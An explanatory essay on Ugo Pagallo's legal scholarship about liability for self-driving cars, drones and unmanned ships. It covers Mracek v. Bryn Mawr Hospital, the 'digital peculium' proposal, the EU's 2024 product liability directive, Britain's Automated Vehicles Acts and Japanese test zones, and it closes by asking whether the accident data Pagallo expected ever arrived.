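# Ugo Pagallo on self-driving cars, drones and other unmanned vehicles

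## Which unmanned vehicles did Pagallo find hard for the law, and why?

Ugo Pagallo, professor of jurisprudence at the University of Turin, has written since the early 2010s about how the law should treat robots. A good part of that work concerns civilian unmanned vehicles, which travel on land, in the air, or on or under water with no human driver or pilot in control on board. These include aerial drones that patrol borders, submersibles that repair oil rigs, and self-driving cars.

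Pagallo asks whether existing legal concepts settle who is responsible when an unmanned vehicle causes harm or makes a deal. He calls a case plain if lawyers agree on how those concepts apply, and hard if they disagree. He thought that most unmanned vehicles of his day produced plain cases, but that self-driving cars would produce hard ones.

### The 2012 article

Pagallo (2012) gave an early statement of this view in *Guns, ships, and chauffeurs*, a ten-page paper in a special issue of the *Journal of Law, Information and Science* on the law of unmanned vehicles. The issue grew out of a much longer article in the same journal, *The Laws of Man over Vehicles Unmanned* by Gogarty and Hagger (2008). The contributors were replying to that article, since the introductory overview by Gogarty and Robinson (2011), *Unmanned vehicles*, updated the account of the technology but left out the legal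 analysis. Davis (2011) discussed the common law in *The (common) law of man over (civilian) vehicles unmanned*, and Gogarty discussed state surveillance in *Unmanned Vehicles, Surveillance Saturation and Prisons of the Mind*.

Gogarty and Hagger thought that self-driving cars would force lawmakers to act. In 2015, Gogarty retold one of their examples in The Conversation's *‘Killer robots’ hit the road*. A child on a bicycle darts into a busy road, and a human driver swerves by reflex, hits a school bus and kills more people than if the car had stayed on course. A court would ask what an ordinary reasonable driver would have done in that instant, and would probably be forgiving. An engineer who programs a car for the same situation decides long beforehand, so cannot claim to have acted by reflex. Their 2008 article concluded that legislatures, not software engineers, should make such choices.

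Pagallo shared the worry about cars, but he was more interested in who would pay for any harm. He wanted a fair balance between protecting people who use unmanned vehicles from being financially ruined by them and ensuring that people who deal with the vehicles can do so safely. He tied the first aim to the use of the technology, not its design and production, so he wanted to protect the owner or passenger rather than the manufacturer. Pagallo (2013) made the argument at greater length a year later in *The Laws of Robots*, which covers crimes, contracts and torts in turn and discusses unmanned vehicles at the end of the chapter on contracts.

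### A plain case: *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*

That chapter begins with the example of a surgical robot, which introduces the legal concepts that the rest of the discussion depends on.

A contract binds people because they agreed to it. A tort is a wrong for which the law imposes a duty to compensate, whether or not the parties had a contract (civil lawyers call this extra-contractual liability). Harming someone on purpose is a tort, and such cases are rarely puzzling. Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault, and American law applies it to sellers of defective products. In each kind of claim, the party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is insufficient.

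In June 2005 a surgical team at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania set out to remove Roland Mracek's cancerous prostate with a da Vinci robot. The federal trial court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described the operation in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009). Partway through, the robot began to display error messages. The surgeons restarted it several times and telephoned technical support, and a company representative came into the operating room to help, but nothing worked. The team finished the operation with ordinary keyhole instruments after a gap of about 45 minutes. Mracek, who afterwards suffered from erectile dysfunction and constant pain, sued both the hospital and the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical.

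Several contracts surrounded the operation. Intuitive had one with the hospital, the hospital had one with Mracek, and insurers stood behind them. Pagallo (2013), in *Contracts*, the chapter in question, stresses that a tort claim can cut across all of these. A manufacturer and a hospital may divide the risk between themselves as they please, but strict product liability can override their arrangement when a patient gets hurt. Mracek made four claims, and he carried the burden of proof on each:

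- For strict product liability, he had to show that the robot had a defect, that the defect existed while the manufacturer still controlled the robot, and that it caused his injuries.
- For breach of warranty, a broken promise about the quality of goods, he had to show much the same.
- For strict malfunction liability he did not have to identify the defect. Circumstantial evidence would do, provided he showed that the robot had malfunctioned and ruled out both abnormal use and other reasonable causes. He still had to link the malfunction to his injuries.
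- For negligence, he had to show that Intuitive owed a duty to meet some standard of conduct, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused him a real loss.

Mracek lost on all four claims without a trial. He had no expert report, and argued that he needed none because a robot that flashes errors and quits is obviously defective. The judge disagreed, citing two earlier cases. Jurors can see for themselves that a chicken-cutting machine with exposed blades is dangerous, but they need an expert to tell them whether a bread truck's bumper is badly designed. The da Vinci robot is more complicated than a bumper, so Mracek needed an expert too. His evidence on causation was even weaker. His own urologist had described the surgery as successful, and nothing in the record suggested that he would have avoided erectile dysfunction if the robot had worked. On appeal he pressed only the malfunction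 claim. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), chiefly because no jury could have inferred from the evidence that the malfunction caused his injuries.

Pagallo considered the case legally simple because a better-prepared plaintiff might have won it using the same concepts of defect, causation and negligence. Lawyers know what to ask when a robot freezes, just as they do when an I-beam fails or a scalpel snaps. He attributed this simplicity to the operating theatre, a controlled setting that limits what the machine can do.

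The argument is sound, but the case is a fairly easy test of it because the da Vinci stopped working and made no decision that anyone could dispute. Pagallo also finds it noteworthy that the hospital dropped out of the suit and left the manufacturer to defend itself alone. Both judgments record a voluntary dismissal, so the hospital's exit is not evidence of how the law divides responsibility between a robot's user and its maker.

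### Risk and uncertainty

To explain why other robots might be harder for the law to handle, Pagallo draws on the economist Frank Knight. In 1921, Knight distinguished measurable dangers from those that are difficult or impossible to quantify, which he called uncertainty, though everyday speech calls both risk. For example, an engineer can estimate how often a building will have poor materials or bear a heavier load than planned, but no one can estimate how often it will fail through a mechanism that hasn't been discovered yet.

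The second kind has proved hard to overcome in the nuclear industry. In the 1950s and 1960s, reactor designers wanted to keep the probability of accidents low but had no method of calculating it. A method matured with the Rasmussen report, an American study of 1975. Specialists have since largely stopped treating the method's results as accurate probabilities of an accident, and instead use them to compare possible chains of events and find weak points in a design. The accidents that matter most are too rare to provide good statistics.

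The distinction matters to lawyers because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and an insurer needs some idea of how often harm occurs before it can set a premium. Pagallo therefore places robots along a spectrum. The da Vinci surgical robot is at the end where risk can be measured. One study he cites found that device malfunctions prevented the completion of 9 out of 350 procedures. Machines that work in open surroundings with broad goals are towards the other end, and their behaviour becomes harder to predict as designers widen both.

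### Drones: dangerous but familiar

The drone accident figures available to Pagallo were alarming. By 2005 the Predator had 32 times as many accidents per flight hour as manned aircraft, the Hunter about 60 times as many and the Pioneer more than 300 times as many. These were American military drones of two decades ago, so the figures are no guide to how safe drones are in 2026.

His civilian example, nearly as old, is a Predator belonging to United States Customs and Border Protection that crashed in the Arizona desert in April 2006. One of its two ground control stations had locked up, and the operator switched to the other without first aligning the consoles, which cut off the fuel. The aircraft glided to within about 100 feet of two homes, and the residents thought a bomb had gone off. Nobody was hurt. American accident investigators blamed pilot error, poor supervision of the programme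 and inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer.

Insurance was correspondingly expensive. Pagallo cites figures from a 2009 article by the legal scholar Geoffrey Rapp. The premium for scientific flights had come to nearly 85% of the operating cost per flight hour. Insuring the aircraft itself could cost 2% of its replacement value, plus 0.5% of the ground station's value and $30,000 per mission.

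Yet he did not count these machines as hard cases. He called the use of some drones ultra-hazardous, but said at the end of the chapter that existing contract and tort law deals properly with the damage they do. His evidence explains why. The accident rate was 32 times the normal one, but it had been measured, so insurers could still set a premium, even if it was ruinous. An operator's slip, lax supervision and bad maintenance caused the Arizona crash, and these are common grounds for negligence claims.

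The chapter is somewhat inconsistent about how danger relates to unpredictability. Its opening pages put ultra-hazardous activities at the far end of the spectrum, where the discussion soon turns to uncertainty, as if danger and unpredictability rose together. Its closing pages treat both the most dangerous drones and the da Vinci surgical robot as tools in human hands. The second view is better, because a machine can be very dangerous and still be quite well understood.

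Pagallo thought drones raised safety problems (loss of control, broken radio links, automated recovery, rules for remote pilots) and, when the police fly them, questions of constitutional rights. Lawmakers were already working on the safety problems. The definition of aircraft in a 2008 European regulation seemed to him broad enough to include drones, and both the European Union and the United States were drafting rules to let them share airspace with commercial traffic.

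### Ships and underwater craft

Pagallo wrote least about craft on and under the water. The craft he discussed explore remote places and repair pipelines and oil rigs, some with considerable autonomy. According to Gogarty and Hagger, the golden age of this field came more than a decade before the boom in aerial drones. Pagallo expected lawmakers to have to amend many clauses of maritime law, including parts of the COLREGs, the 1972 convention on preventing collisions at sea. But he placed these craft close to the da Vinci surgical robot, because lawyers could assess both as they had assessed earlier inventions, by the probability of an accident and the cost of its consequences.

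For the machines he had in mind, this seems right. Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy note in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles* that marine research craft tend to operate too far from other users of the sea to endanger them. Crewless cargo ships are different. Carey (2017) argued that the law might class them as unseaworthy, which would strip their owners of protections under the main treaties on carriage by sea and could void their insurance. The ships might also be unable to comply with the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The shipmaster's legal duties would fall to several other people, and local pilotage laws could keep the ships out of some ports.

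These views can now be tested against a safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. The IMO began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032.

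Much of the code fits Pagallo's expectation. It holds crewless ships to the level of safety expected of conventional ones and keeps them under the existing treaty on safety at sea. The master's role has survived, at least on paper, since the master retains overall responsibility at all times, even from an office on shore. During the drafting, MarineLink reported a decision that ships with no crew must still have a plan for assisting people in distress, which is an old duty of seafarers.

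Other parts fit less well. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) found that an advanced draft of the code defines an autonomous ship by the absence of human intervention but also requires human oversight. The draft acknowledges this central contradiction without resolving it. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats marine pollution as an act by humans, and Friedman asks whether a spill caused directly by an autonomous system would count as pollution. A court could plausibly reply that the people who sent the ship to sea caused the pollution through it. Still, a dispute over whether an old legal term covers a new machine is what Pagallo means by a hard case. He was right about survey craft, but his confidence looks somewhat premature for cargo ships. The long wait for binding rules is only weak evidence of this, since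 treaties are slow whatever their subject.

### Self-driving cars

When Pagallo was writing, self-driving cars were still experimental. No vehicle finished the desert race that DARPA, the American military's research agency, held in 2004, but five finished the next one in 2005. By 2010 Google's cars had driven 230,000 km with some human intervention and 1,600 km without any. Nevada passed the first law on autonomous vehicles in June 2011.

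One reason Pagallo found self-driving cars hard for the law was that their risks were poorly known. Roads are complicated and full of people, and nobody had the accident statistics. He thought the risks were more like those of drones than those of craft on the ocean floor. This difficulty should shrink as the cars are driven more, because he expected programmes like Google's to produce enough data to set insurance premiums. The same data would help set the size of the digital peculium, a fund attached to the car that would pay for the harm it did.

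His other reasons do not depend on data, and the first is delegation. The owner of what Pagallo calls an AI chauffeur, a system that does the driving, hands over decisions such as when to brake and how to avoid somebody else's reckless manoeuvre. Lawyers are used to treating a machine as its user's instrument, but he thought that description fitted badly once the machine was making the choices.

For Pagallo, this means that the person who let the car drive need not bear the consequences. Responsibility might fall on the designer, the manufacturer, the dealer or the user, or be divided among several of them. Car sharing makes it even harder to decide who is responsible, because many people use the same car in turn. Gogarty and Hagger had already asked how a court should determine fault when a human and a computer share control, and who is at fault when the computer alone was driving. The American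 lawyer Curtis Karnow went further and predicted that legal causation itself would break down for such machines, but Pagallo did not think one had to accept that conclusion.

Self-driving cars are also hard for the law because they raise problems of contract and tort at once. Pagallo compares the AI chauffeur with a robot trader, a program that buys and sells for its owner. Both make decisions that their owners never reviewed, but the trader mostly affects people who chose to do business with it, and contract law can protect them. An AI chauffeur may make contracts too, for instance by accepting a fare, but it can also run over someone who has no dealings with its owner.

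Product liability would apply to a car, as it does to the da Vinci, because both are products, but *Mracek* suggests that few injured people might be able to prove their case. A car can work exactly as its makers built it and still misjudge a cyclist. Under the rules that defeated Mracek, the cyclist would have to prove a defect in the car's software, very likely with the help of an expert, and that software is much harder to understand than a frozen robot arm.

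In Pagallo's account, autonomy alone does not make a vehicle hard for the law, since he found autonomous underwater craft easy. The difficulty arises when people delegate decisions to a vehicle that operates among many others who never agreed to the risk. In 2013 that described cars, but it would also describe a drone delivering parcels over a city with no pilot watching, or a crewless freighter in a crowded strait. His division by land, air and water therefore holds only as long as the vehicles keep to the jobs he described.

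## Who should pay when a self-driving car causes harm?

Lawyers have traditionally treated a robot as a tool and held its user responsible for everything it does. Pagallo thinks this is unfair to people who use self-driving cars. He proposes giving the car its own fund to pay for the harm it causes, in addition to compulsory insurance. He first developed the argument for software that makes contracts, such as robot traders, and most of the proposal's problems come from extending it to cars.

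### The robot as a tool

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, an American model law of 1999, states the tool view. It binds anyone who uses an "electronic agent" to what the agent does, even if no human reviewed the agent's actions. A United Nations working group on electronic contracts reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

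On this view, a deal that a robot makes for its owner binds her as if she had made it herself. She can't get out of it by pleading that she never intended it or that the robot made a serious mistake. She may claim against the manufacturer, but she then has the same burden of proof that Roland Mracek failed to meet, so in practice she will often bear the loss.

Pagallo objects to the tool view because people delegate real decisions to robots. He argues that a contract made by a robot binds the owner because she gave the robot authority to decide. The tool view supposes that the contract binds her because she wanted those terms, but she may never have seen them.

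*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* objects that current robots are not agents, because they have no intentional mental states and pursue goals that humans set. But Pagallo's argument doesn't require robots to have minds. He points to experiments with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that make bids and offers at random, except that they can't make ones that would lose them money. Markets made up only of these programs still tend towards the prices and quantities that economists expect of competitive markets. He infers that the rules of trade can make a robot's bid meaningful, whatever goes on inside the robot.

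A better reply is that delegation doesn't determine who pays. A haulage company delegates decisions to its lorry drivers and still has to pay for their negligent accidents. So Pagallo needs a further objection, that the effects of a robot's decisions need not all fall on the person who delegated them. If a robot offers a house for the price of a sandwich, the buyer must know something has gone wrong. Contract law would normally let the seller cancel the deal, but under the tool view she would have to honour it.

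He also complains that the tool view doesn't distinguish between a robot's makers, operators and users. They control different things, so they should answer for different mistakes.

### Three kinds of error

Pagallo divides responsibility using a classification from Samir Chopra and Laurence White's 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. A specification error is a mistake in the robot's instructions. In an induction error, the robot accepts a deal that its principal (the person it acts for) would reject, because it has generalised wrongly from deals the principal would accept. A malfunction is a failure of hardware or software. Chopra and White want each loss to fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Pagallo summarises the results roughly as follows.

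| Who should answer? | Specification error | Induction error | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, when the robot acts for the operator | Yes | Yes | Sometimes not |
| User, when the robot acts for the user | Yes | No | Sometimes not |
| Third party who deals with the robot | No | No | Sometimes |

An online shop operates software that acts for it. If the shop's instructions make a book far too cheap, a customer may take the price for a special offer, so the shop should bear the loss. If a malfunction is obvious to the customer, she shouldn't profit from it. On an auction site, by contrast, the bidding program acts for the bidder. She should be liable for entering the wrong limit, but the site should be liable for the program's bad inferences, because it controls the design. Under the tool view, whoever the software acts for would pay in every case.

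Driverless taxis can illustrate the table, though Pagallo doesn't apply it to them himself. The passenger is the user and the taxi company is the operator. A passenger who types in the wrong town pays for the long ride, because she gave the wrong instructions. A taxi that has learned she accepts small tolls might take a €60 tunnel to save her two minutes. The company should pay that toll, because it controls how the taxi learns. If a software fault makes the taxi offer a car park €4,000 for an hour's stay, the car park's owner can't keep the money.

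Crashes fit the table less well. If a taxi misjudges a cyclist because it has generalised badly from other cyclists, it has made something like an induction error, and the table sensibly places the cost on the company, not the passenger. But the table sometimes leaves the cost of a malfunction with the third party, on the ground that she could have spotted it, and a cyclist hit by a taxi whose brakes have failed could not have done so. The table also has no row for the manufacturer, whose liability Pagallo sets aside at this point, although it may well have written the software that drives the car.

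### The digital peculium

Roman law classed slaves as things, yet some ran shops, banks and estates and made binding contracts. A master could entrust a slave with a *peculium*, a sum of money or other property that the master still legally owned. People who did business with the slave could claim payment from this fund, and the master was usually liable only up to its value. Pagallo compares the arrangement to an early limited company.

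A related rule let a master put up a notice restricting the business that a slave could do for him. According to Justinian's *Digest*, the sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing, the notice had to hang in front of the shop, in letters that people could read from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain destroyed the notice, the master was liable despite the restriction. Customers were therefore subject to the restriction only if they could have known about it.

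In Pagallo's digital version, a fund attached to the robot pays what the robot owes, and the user owes nothing more except what compulsory insurance requires. He also suggests that the robot alone might be liable, and recommends this particularly for AI chauffeurs. Neither the user nor the operator of the car would then have to pay for its unpredictable malfunctions.

In an example with invented figures, a self-driving car with a fund of €200,000 hits a pedestrian. Her losses come to €900,000, and she can't prove a case against the manufacturer.

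| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Fund pays | Insurer pays | Owner pays | Pedestrian bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund only, owner's liability capped | €200,000 | €0 | €0 | €700,000 |
| Fund, plus insurance up to €500,000 | €200,000 | €500,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| Fund, plus insurance up to €1 million | €200,000 | €700,000 | €0 | €0 |
| No fund or insurance, owner fully liable | €0 | €0 | €900,000 | €0 |

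With no fund or insurance, the pedestrian gets her money only if the owner has it, and the owner may be ruined, which is what Pagallo wants to prevent. The fund on its own protects the owner by leaving the pedestrian to bear €700,000 of the loss. Generous insurance protects them both for the price of a premium, and the fund then does little more than cover the first part of the claim, like the excess on an ordinary policy. If the car hits somebody else before the owner has topped up the fund, that person gets nothing from it. Insurance provides most of the protection here, although Pagallo mentions it only in brackets when he introduces the cap.

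### Strangers on the road

The cap is tolerable in contract law because a company thinking of trading with a robot can inspect its fund, ask for more security or refuse to deal, but a pedestrian can't check the fund of every car before she crosses the road. *Robot as Legal Person* makes a related objection, that holding robots accountable may conceal the people who are really responsible and pass the risks of their work to anyone who shares a space with the machines.

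Pagallo partly accepts this. At the end of his chapter, he says that protecting strangers takes more than the peculium. They also need what Roman jurists called Aquilian protection, under which people must compensate others for damage they cause through their own fault. He mentions existing models for this, including strict liability for dangerous animals and an employer's liability for employees.

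Pagallo still thinks that the peculium could govern some road accidents, but he doesn't explain how the cap would fit with a tort claim. If the pedestrian can sue the owner for the other €700,000, the cap doesn't protect the owner, and if she can't, she has no way to recover the rest from him in tort. Pagallo would have to give up either the cap or full protection for strangers, at least where insurance doesn't cover the difference.

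### Should liability discourage self-driving cars?

Pagallo wants a cap because he fears that strict liability will discourage people from using robots. He disagrees with Richard Posner, an American judge and leading figure in the economics of law, who thought that discouraging people could be good.

Negligence law gives drivers a reason to drive carefully but little reason to drive less, because a careful driver doesn't pay for the accidents she still causes. Strict liability makes her pay for those too. In *Economic Analysis of Law*, first published in 1973, Posner argued that the best way to control accidents from an activity is often to do less of it. New activities tend to be dangerous because nobody has much experience in dealing with them, and their novelty implies that good substitutes exist, since people can carry on doing what they did before.

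Pagallo replies that owners will hesitate to use machines that do a lot of good. This argument has some force for self-driving cars, because the usual alternative is a human driver, who is also dangerous. If owners must pay for every accident their self-driving cars cause, while human drivers pay only for careless ones, the law could push people towards driving themselves. Whether that would be more dangerous has to be judged from accident records.

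Even if they are, a cap is a poor remedy. It moves part of the cost of accidents to injured pedestrians, who in effect subsidise the car's owner, without reducing the total. Insurance deals with the fear of ruin without shifting that cost to the injured.

Another option from the economics of tort law is manufacturer residual liability. Users and victims bear the losses that come from their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. This would cover accidents that ordinary product liability misses, such as those that happen because a car has no data showing that one stretch of road is unusually slippery or that teenagers race on a certain street. Leaving such facts out of the software isn't a defect in the usual sense, so the manufacturer would pay nothing under conventional rules. Residual liability would make it pay, which gives it a reason to build cars that learn about local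 hazards and share what they learn. In a formal model, the rule comes close to giving everyone the right incentives to take care, make robots safer, adopt the safer ones and use them the right amount. For road accidents it looks better than the peculium, because it protects careful owners from liability without capping victims' compensation.

No-fault compensation would pay victims without anyone having to decide who was to blame. *Management of Medico-Legal Risks in Digital Health Era*, a review of the medical literature, reports that a scholar named Zech suggested in 2021 that social insurance could compensate patients this way. The same could work for injured cyclists. It would help in a situation that *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* describes, where the victim has no remedy because a court decides that nobody's conduct was closely enough connected to the harm. But,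 as Zech recognised, developers and users who never face liability lose a reason to control the risk. Charging manufacturers according to their accident records might restore some of that incentive.

### Accountability without personhood

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. A group of AI and robotics experts attacked the idea in an open letter in April 2018. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, argued that much of this debate confused legal persons, which have rights and duties of their own, with accountable agents, which can create rights and obligations in business without being persons in law. The European Union, for example, operated for almost two decades before it acquired legal personality. New Zealand, on the other hand,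 made the Whanganui river a legal person for reasons unrelated to its accountability in contract or tort.

Pagallo recommended that lawmakers drop the idea of full legal personhood for robots in the medium term, since robots are not self-conscious and can't suffer. But he wanted them to consider a peculium for self-driving cars when responsibility is hard to divide, and to test it by experiment. He distinguished the two more clearly than in 2013, when he had likened robots with sole liability to traditional artificial persons.

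The distinction addresses the argument about robots' rights but not the one about money. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that a robot's account could run out of money. Both could happen just as easily with an accountable agent as with a legal person. Pagallo conceded that the danger was real, but thought it an empirical question whether registers, insurance or a peculium could control it.

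He also compared the peculium to the public funds that many countries set up for victims of road accidents, in addition to compulsory motor insurance. The comparison suggests a better use for the peculium than the one he proposed in 2013. It could pay victims who can't recover damages from an insurer or anybody else, without limiting what anyone owes.

### Product liability in the European Union

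The law has since developed largely without the peculium. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Cars that reach the market earlier stay under the old directive of 1985. According to Dumančić and Vuletić's *Liability for damages caused by autonomous driving vehicles*, lawyers disputed whether the old directive covered software. The new directive expressly covers it. Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect arose after the sale, but not if it was caused by their own software update or their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

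Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they get help that Mracek didn't have. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It will also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Under such rules, Mracek might well have established a defect, but he could still have lost because his evidence on causation was weak.

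Dumančić and Vuletić conclude that a fully self-driving car that causes damage is defective, because nobody on board needed to control it. This conclusion seems hasty, because the legal test is whether the car provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires, and a very good car can still hit someone who steps out from behind a van. Manufacturers also have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law removes that defence. Pagallo considered self-driving cars hard cases because of their unpredictable behaviour, so some of the victims he had in mind could still lose their claims.

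If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The European Union has thus adopted Pagallo's idea of dividing responsibility, but the victim doesn't have to work out each company's share. EU law doesn't allow contracts or national laws to limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive, so a peculium couldn't cap that debt. If nobody who is liable can pay, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without using public revenue. Pagallo's 2018 comparison suggests a similar backstop.

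The directive doesn't help someone who claims that a taxi company was careless. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and, under some conditions, presume causation. The Polish government wanted to keep working on it during its presidency of the EU Council in early 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. But the Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree and withdrew it that October, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* records. Fault-based claims therefore remain a matter for national law, alongside compulsory motor insurance.

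### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Britain's rule is based on insurance and is set out in the first part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, *Automated vehicles* (2022). If an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone who suffers damage, including the policyholder. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The insurer, which can afford the experts, therefore has to fight a case like Mracek's.

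In the invented example, the pedestrian would receive the full €900,000 if her losses came from personal injury, because the Act caps only property damage. She would get less if her own carelessness contributed to the accident. If the owner had tampered with the software in breach of the policy, or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update, the insurer would still have to pay her but could recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

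This protects careful owners from financial ruin, as Pagallo wanted, with the insurer paying instead of the fund. Neither the Act nor the European directive addresses his suggestion that the car itself could be accountable.

However, the rule covers only vehicles on a government list, and only while no individual is controlling the car or needs to monitor it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace the list with an authorisation system but keep the insurer's liability, according to HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026). The government plans to implement the 2024 Act in 2027, according to the *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Where a car has no user in charge, the duty to insure it will depend on who owns the car and on the terms of the operator's licence, as Hogan Lovells explain.

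London's first robotaxis may fall outside the rule for now. Wayve, a British company, supplies them to Uber. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) reported in September that the cars are licensed for private hire, so the law requires a human in the driver's seat. A permit for driverless services existed, but nobody was using it. If the person in the seat has to watch the road, the car isn't "driving itself" as the 2018 Act defines it, and an injured cyclist would have to fall back on the ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

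## How should rules for self-driving cars be made while the risks are unclear?

Pagallo thinks lawmakers should experiment before they settle the rules for self-driving cars. In *Three Lessons Learned for Intelligent Transport Systems that Abide by the Law* (2016), he presents this as the first of three lessons from some fifteen years of legal debate about robots. The second is that people who still disagree after the experiments should look for reasonable compromises. The third is that more and more law will take the form of design, which brings its own dangers.

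### Whom should the car harm?

The article opens with a widely discussed problem in 2016, in which a self-driving car can avoid running over several pedestrians only by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about such cases. Most approved of cars that would sacrifice the passenger to save more people, but they preferred to ride in a car that protected them. They were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required the sacrifice. The researchers concluded that such a law might lead to more deaths, because people would put off switching to a safer technology.

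Pagallo recommends taking this research "with a pinch of salt", partly because ordinary accidents were killing about 25,000 people a year on the European Union's roads, and he wanted lawmakers to think about those deaths first. But this is hardly an objection to Bonnefon and his colleagues, who were themselves worried about delaying safer cars. The 25,000 deaths also count in favour of self-driving cars only if the cars crash less than people do, and Pagallo admits in the same article that the data on their risks were inadequate.

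He also points out that programmers could give a car many different kinds of ethics. They could write duties and prohibitions directly into its logic, derive rules from principles such as doing no harm, or have it judge actions by their results. In a companion paper, *Even Angels Need the Rules*, he adds that agreeing on one of these would not settle the law. Someone could still get into legal trouble over a robot that always produced the best results, because liability sometimes depends on intentions, and an owner could be strictly liable even if the robot's intentions were perfect.

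That is a good point about liability, but it doesn't address the dilemma. Someone still has to program the car, and as Gogarty observed, an engineer can't claim to have acted by reflex. Pagallo returns to the question twice later in the article, and each time he proposes a way to make rules rather than a specific rule.

### Suspending the rules to test them

Pagallo's method relies on a distinction that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew in 1961. Primary rules, such as speed limits or a rule that makes owners pay for accidents, govern conduct. Secondary rules of change govern how people make, alter or suspend primary rules. For example, a statute might let a minister lift the speed limit on a test road. Pagallo argues that the more people disagree about the primary rules, the more useful the rules of change become.

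Pagallo saw a deadlock in strict liability, which discourages companies from testing robots in public. Without tests, nobody collects the accident data that insurers and courts need, and lawmakers have no evidence on which to replace strict liability with something better.

Pagallo's main example of how to make rules while the risks are unclear was Japan's special zones, or *Tokku*. The Cabinet Office approved the first in November 2003, covering Fukuoka prefecture and the city of Kitakyushu. Inside a zone, the authorities relax particular laws so that researchers can test robots among the public. The laws varied by zone: road traffic in Fukuoka, radio in Kansai in 2005, privacy in Kyoto in 2008, and safety governance and tax in Tsukuba in 2011. A zone at Sagami dealt with highway traffic law in 2013, which made it the most relevant to self-driving cars.

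The zones test whether robots do their jobs in ways that people find acceptable and comfortable. Pagallo hoped they would also show how people lose control of robots, how robots react in different surroundings, and how to handle permits, consent to data collection and insurance. Lawmakers can learn a lot about most of these things from patient observation of a few robots.

Tests with a small number of cars can't reveal much about rare accidents. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that human drivers in four American urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or about once every 45 million miles. By a standard rule of thumb, a fleet must drive three times that distance, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash before statisticians can be 95% confident that its rate is lower. Twenty test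 cars that each drove 30,000 miles a year would need more than 220 years to drive that far.

Pagallo's other example was the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which the US Department of Transportation issued in September 2016. While Japan suspends rules in chosen places, the American policy was voluntary guidance for the whole country, and it avoided favouring any particular kind of self-driving car. Pagallo connects it with Justice Louis Brandeis's idea, from a 1932 Supreme Court case, that one state can try out a law while the others watch. State experiments allow much bigger trials than special zones do, but everyone who uses a permissive state's roads takes part, whether or not they want to.

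Pagallo grants that neither method is sure to produce the right primary rules. After a trial, people may still disagree about what the law should achieve. Or they may agree on an aim, such as softening strict liability, but disagree about whether privacy or transparency should come next.

More seriously, Pagallo doesn't say which rules a zone should suspend. If it relaxes only traffic law, strict liability still discourages testing, so the deadlock remains. Relaxing liability too would leave injured bystanders to bear the losses from testing.

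As adopted, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 required each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authorities' guidance in good faith is not fined under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it injures. This seems right, since compensation is owed to the victim and not, like a fine, to the state.

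The idea of a test zone has spread well beyond Japan, but the EU's version, the regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act, does little for self-driving cars. The Act largely leaves vehicles to the EU's separate legislation on vehicle approval, and its sandbox provisions apply to them only to the extent that this legislation has adopted the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

### Did the data arrive?

In 2013 Pagallo expected test programmes like Google's to yield enough data to price insurance. In 2016 he wrote that the data were still lacking, although self-driving cars had by then covered millions of miles. Google's project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, so his forecast can be tested directly against its record.

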